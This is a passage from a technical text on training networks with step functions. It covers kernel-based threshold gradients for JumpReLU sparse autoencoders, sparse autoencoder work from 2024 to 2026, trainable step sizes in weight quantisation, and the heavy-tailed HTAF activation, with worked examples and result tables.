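The population loss has a slope in θ for the same reason that the loss of the single step with target g(x) = x has one. Take one feature whose direction d has length 1, and let r be what remains of x after subtracting the constant c and the contributions of the other features. For an example exactly at the threshold, the squared error is |r|² with the feature off and |r − θd|² with it on.

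Raising θ by a small amount h switches the feature off for the examples with pre-activations between θ and θ + h. These make up a fraction p(θ)h of the data, where p is the density of the pre-activation. Each of them gains |r|² − |r − θd|² in error and saves λ. Dividing by h gives

dL/dθ = p(θ) · (E[2θ d·r − θ² | π = θ] − λ),

where the average covers only examples at the threshold.

In the simplest case, the input is a single number x, uniform between 0 and 1, and the autoencoder computes x̂ = x · H(x − θ). Then r = x, and the slope is θ² − λ. The best threshold is √λ, where the error that the feature removes equals the penalty λ for using it. With λ = 0.16, the best threshold is 0.4. At θ = 0.5 the slope is 0.09, so gradient descent lowers the threshold.

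### A kernel estimate from one batch

Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope from the examples near θ, using kernel density estimation. With a window of width ε centred on θ and a batch of N examples, the estimate is

1/(Nε) · Σ [2θ d·(x − x̂) − λ],

where the sum runs over the examples inside the window. Backpropagation computes exactly this quantity if it uses −θ/ε as the derivative of JumpReLU with respect to θ inside the window, −1/ε as the derivative of the step in the penalty, and 0 for both outside it. The forward pass contains no noise, because the scatter of the data does the smoothing.

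Like other straight-through estimates, this one replaces the on-off difference with a slope, but here the errors on the two sides of the threshold cancel. The first term is 2θ d·r just below the threshold and 2θ d·r − 2θ² just above it. In a narrow window, about half the examples lie on each side, so the average is 2θ d·r − θ², which equals the on-off difference.

The width of the window still matters. Suppose ten examples lie at 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, with θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.16. Since 2θ is 1, an example in the window contributes x − 0.16 if it is below the threshold and −0.16 if it is above.

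With ε = 0.2, the window contains 0.45 and 0.55. Their contributions are 0.29 and −0.16, and dividing the sum by Nε = 2 gives an estimate of 0.065. With ε = 0.8, the window contains eight examples whose contributions sum to −0.08, so the estimate is −0.01. With ε = 0.04, the window is empty and the estimate is 0. The table also gives the mean and scatter of the estimate over random batches.

| Width ε | Estimate from the ten examples | Mean over random batches | Standard deviation, 10 examples | Standard deviation, 4,096 examples |
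|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.16 | 0.0082 |
| 0.8 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0030 |

The correct slope is 0.09. The narrow window is nearly unbiased, but about two thirds of batches of ten have no examples inside it. A single example inside it would give an estimate of 0.825 at 0.49 and −0.4 at 0.51. The wide window gives steady estimates with the wrong sign, because it includes examples for which the feature is worth much less than it is at the threshold. A larger batch reduces the scatter but not the bias, so narrow windows work better with large batches.

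Rajamanoharan and colleagues used batches of 4,096 and rescaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1. With this scaling, they found that ε = 0.001 worked well across models and layers. Triangular and Gaussian windows gave results similar to those of the rectangular window. They trained the logarithm of θ, which keeps the threshold positive.

The estimate covers only the threshold. Raising a feature's encoder bias also switches the feature on for some examples, but the backward pass leaves out this effect. In the one-number example, adding a bias to the pre-activation would lower the population loss at a rate of 0.09, but the computed gradient for that bias is 0 because every active example is already reconstructed perfectly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues accept a similar omission for the sparsity penalty, which adjusts only the thresholds, while the reconstruction loss alone trains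 the other parameters.

Another way to make the count trainable is to penalise probabilities. *Switchable Activation Networks* (Ale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each unit of a network an on-off gate with a sigmoid probability and adds up the probabilities instead of the open gates. This sum has a slope everywhere, but it can differ greatly from the count. A hundred gates with probability 0.49 add 49 to the penalty, although none is open at a cut-off of 0.5. Ale and colleagues warn that a network evaluated with the probabilities can appear almost perfectly accurate even when very few gates pass the cut-off, because later normalisation layers undo the scaling by the probabilities.

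### Sparse autoencoders from 2024 to 2026

The original experiments used Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google with 9 billion weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features at three layers. They compared JumpReLU with gated autoencoders, which use a separate calculation to decide which features are active, and TopK autoencoders, which keep only the K largest pre-activations. The main test replaced the model's activations with their reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

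At equal sparsity, JumpReLU autoencoders consistently gave better reconstructions than gated autoencoders and matched or slightly beat TopK autoencoders. Five people rated 405 features and found those from all three types similarly interpretable. Fewer than 0.06% of JumpReLU features fired on more than 10% of tokens (the words and word fragments the model reads), and these tended to be harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the method a "mild improvement".

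In December 2025, Google DeepMind used this method on a much larger scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. The team kept ε = 0.001 but replaced the fixed penalty per active feature with a penalty on the squared distance between the number of active features and a target. They added a second penalty on features that fire too often. This penalty can be trained because a feature's firing rate is the average of the same step function, so the same window supplies its slope. An aggressive version eliminated all features that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

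He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU autoencoders on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, again with ε = 0.001. Doubling the target from 80 to 160 active features had little effect on the share of activation variance the autoencoders captured, but it generally helped the models keep their original performance.

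Whether a width of 0.001 is large or small depends on the scale of the activations. Zhu et al. (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, found that this scale varies so much between models and layers that training became highly sensitive to its settings. Dividing the activations by their overall standard deviation restored stable training on models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Their starting threshold of 0.5 is not directly comparable with the 0.001 used in the Gemma work because the two are on different scales. Even with a common scale, one width may not suit every case. Rajamanoharan has written that a fixed width can be too wide for some cases, and that adapting it during training would require a reliable method.

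JumpReLU's extra settings have limited its popularity. According to the post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most practitioners prefer BatchTopK because it is much easier to train and is also considered state of the art. BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch. Anthropic published changes to JumpReLU training in January 2025, but without code or benchmarks, and few people used them until a common software library added them.

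In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe the two as nearly equivalent in quality. They built artificial activations from 16,384 known features to check which ones an autoencoder recovered, and no type of autoencoder recovered them perfectly. A better threshold gradient would not by itself solve that problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

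### Rounding weights to a few levels

Low-bit language models use step functions to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A weight limited to −1, 0 and 1 carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, so the model could shrink to about 1.4 gigabytes.

Rounding a finished model to so few levels can damage it. Quantisation-aware training rounds the weights during training, so that the network can adapt. A quantiser with step size Δ computes

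q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ),

limited to the levels from −QΔ to QΔ. Training applies the straight-through rule to real-valued copies of the weights, as in the binarised networks of 2016, with a replacement derivative of 1 inside the range and usually 0 outside it.

The step size can also be trained. It affects q in two ways. A weight that rounds to level k has q = kΔ, so raising Δ moves its level at rate k. This is an ordinary derivative, like that of a step's height. Raising Δ also moves the thresholds between levels, which lie at odd multiples of Δ/2, and the ordinary derivative leaves this out. Treating rounding as the identity in the backward pass and applying the product rule adds a term for it:

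∂q/∂Δ = round(w/Δ) − w/Δ.

For weights beyond the outermost levels, the derivative is Q or −Q.

Suppose four weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 share a three-level quantiser with step size Δ, and the loss is half the sum of their squared rounding errors. At Δ = 0.5 they round to 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their contributions to the gradient are 0.02, 0.08, −0.1 and −0.4, so gradient descent increases Δ. It stops at Δ = 0.791 with a loss of 0.0492, although the best value, Δ = 0.75, gives a loss of 0.0475.

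Using the ordinary derivative alone would have given 0.75, because a weight halfway between two levels is equally far from both, so crossing a threshold does not change the rounding error. Crossing a threshold generally does change the loss of a whole network, so the ordinary derivative is incomplete in that case. But the added term −w/Δ applies to every weight in the range, however far from a threshold, whereas the window for JumpReLU includes only examples close to the threshold.

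A feature's pre-activation varies from example to example, so averaging over the data smooths its threshold. A weight has the same value for every example, so even with unlimited data the loss is piecewise constant in the real-valued copy of a single weight, and there is no density over examples to estimate. The kernel argument can justify training the thresholds of quantised activations, but for quantised weights the straight-through rule remains a heuristic, supported by results in special cases such as the recovery of binary weights from Gaussian data.

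### The heavy-tailed activation of 2026

Like Wilson's sigmoid networks, a network with binary hidden activations can train with a smooth function in both passes and switch to hard steps afterwards. To avoid the vanishing slope of a steep sigmoid, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, put a hyperbolic tangent inside the logistic function s:

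HTAF(a) = s(α₁ · tanh(α₀a)).

The name stands for "heavy-tailed activation function". The function's slope at the threshold is α₀α₁/4, the same as that of a sigmoid with steepness α₀α₁. Far from the threshold, its slope falls in proportion to e^(−2α₀|a|), whereas the sigmoid's falls in proportion to e^(−α₀α₁|a|), so its slope falls more slowly than the sigmoid's when α₁ is above 2.

Park and colleagues proved how large the two parameters must be for the output to stay within a chosen distance of the hard step. To keep the output within 0.1 of the step at every input more than 0.1 from the threshold, the product α₀α₁ should be about 22, which gives a slope of 5.5 at the threshold. All the functions compared in the table have this slope there.

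| Activation | Slope at a = 0.1 | Slope at a = 0.5 | Slope at a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.073 | 2.13 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶⁵ |
| Sigmoid, steepness 22 | 1.98 | 0.00037 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| HTAF, α₀ = 2, α₁ = 11 | 1.94 | 0.0021 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Arctangent | 1.38 | 0.073 | 0.0046 |

The tail is heavy only in comparison with the first two rows, and the arctangent keeps a far larger slope. When the forward pass uses the same function, a larger slope far from the threshold keeps the output further from 1, because the remaining gap equals the area under the rest of the slope. At a = 0.5, the arctangent version outputs 0.963 and HTAF outputs 0.9998, so replacing the arctangent with a hard step after training would change the outputs more than replacing HTAF would.

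With the product α₀α₁ fixed at 22, reducing α₀ slows the decay but raises α₁, which lowers the whole tail. At a = 2, the slope is 5 × 10⁻⁷ for α₀ = 2, but 10⁻⁹ for α₀ = 1 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for α₀ = 5. The best α₀, like the best noise level, depends on the distance from the threshold. Park and colleagues likewise found that extreme values made training unstable.

They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 categories. All three used hard steps during testing. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

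| Network and data | HTAF | Straight-through | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Spiking, CIFAR-100 | 66.9% | 63.9% | 66.2% |
| Binary weights and activations, CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 75.3% | 60.6% |
| Binary weights and activations, CIFAR-100 | 46.1% | 45.2% | 31.3% |
| Hard activations only, CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 83.3% | 74.5% |
| Hard activations only, CIFAR-100 | 57.6% | 56.7% | 45.6% |

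HTAF beat the sigmoid in every comparison and the straight-through estimator in five of six, though three of those five wins were by about a point or less. The tuning favoured HTAF, because Park and colleagues chose its parameters from six pairs, but in the spiking and hard-activation networks they tested the straight-through estimator with three replacement derivatives of fixed width and did not try the arctangent. Their binary networks also did much worse on CIFAR-10 than those of Courbariaux and colleagues, which reached about 90% accuracy in 2016 with a different architecture.

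On tabular data, HTAF had a clearer advantage, but binary activations still reduced accuracy. In predicting the age of abalone, a network with hard steps had a typical error of 2.11 when trained with HTAF and 2.62 with the straight-through estimator, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary network.

In networks without batch normalisation, the gradient in the first layer stayed usable with three or four hidden layers but vanished with five. Reducing α₀ did not reliably restore it, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their function cannot eliminate vanishing gradients. Making only one layer binary does much less harm. An image transformer with hard steps only in the last layer before the classifier scored 89.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.6% for the original.

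They also tested binary activations in two 32-layer language models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, by replacing the smooth activation function with a hard step in the last 4, 8 and up to all 32 layers. They then fine-tuned the models for 5,000 steps on tests of common-sense reasoning. Accuracy fell as more layers became binary, though less with HTAF than with the straight-through estimator. Because the models had learned their weights with smooth activations and were fine-tuned only briefly, the experiment measures how well a finished model tolerates one-bit activations. A model trained with them from the start might lose less accuracy.
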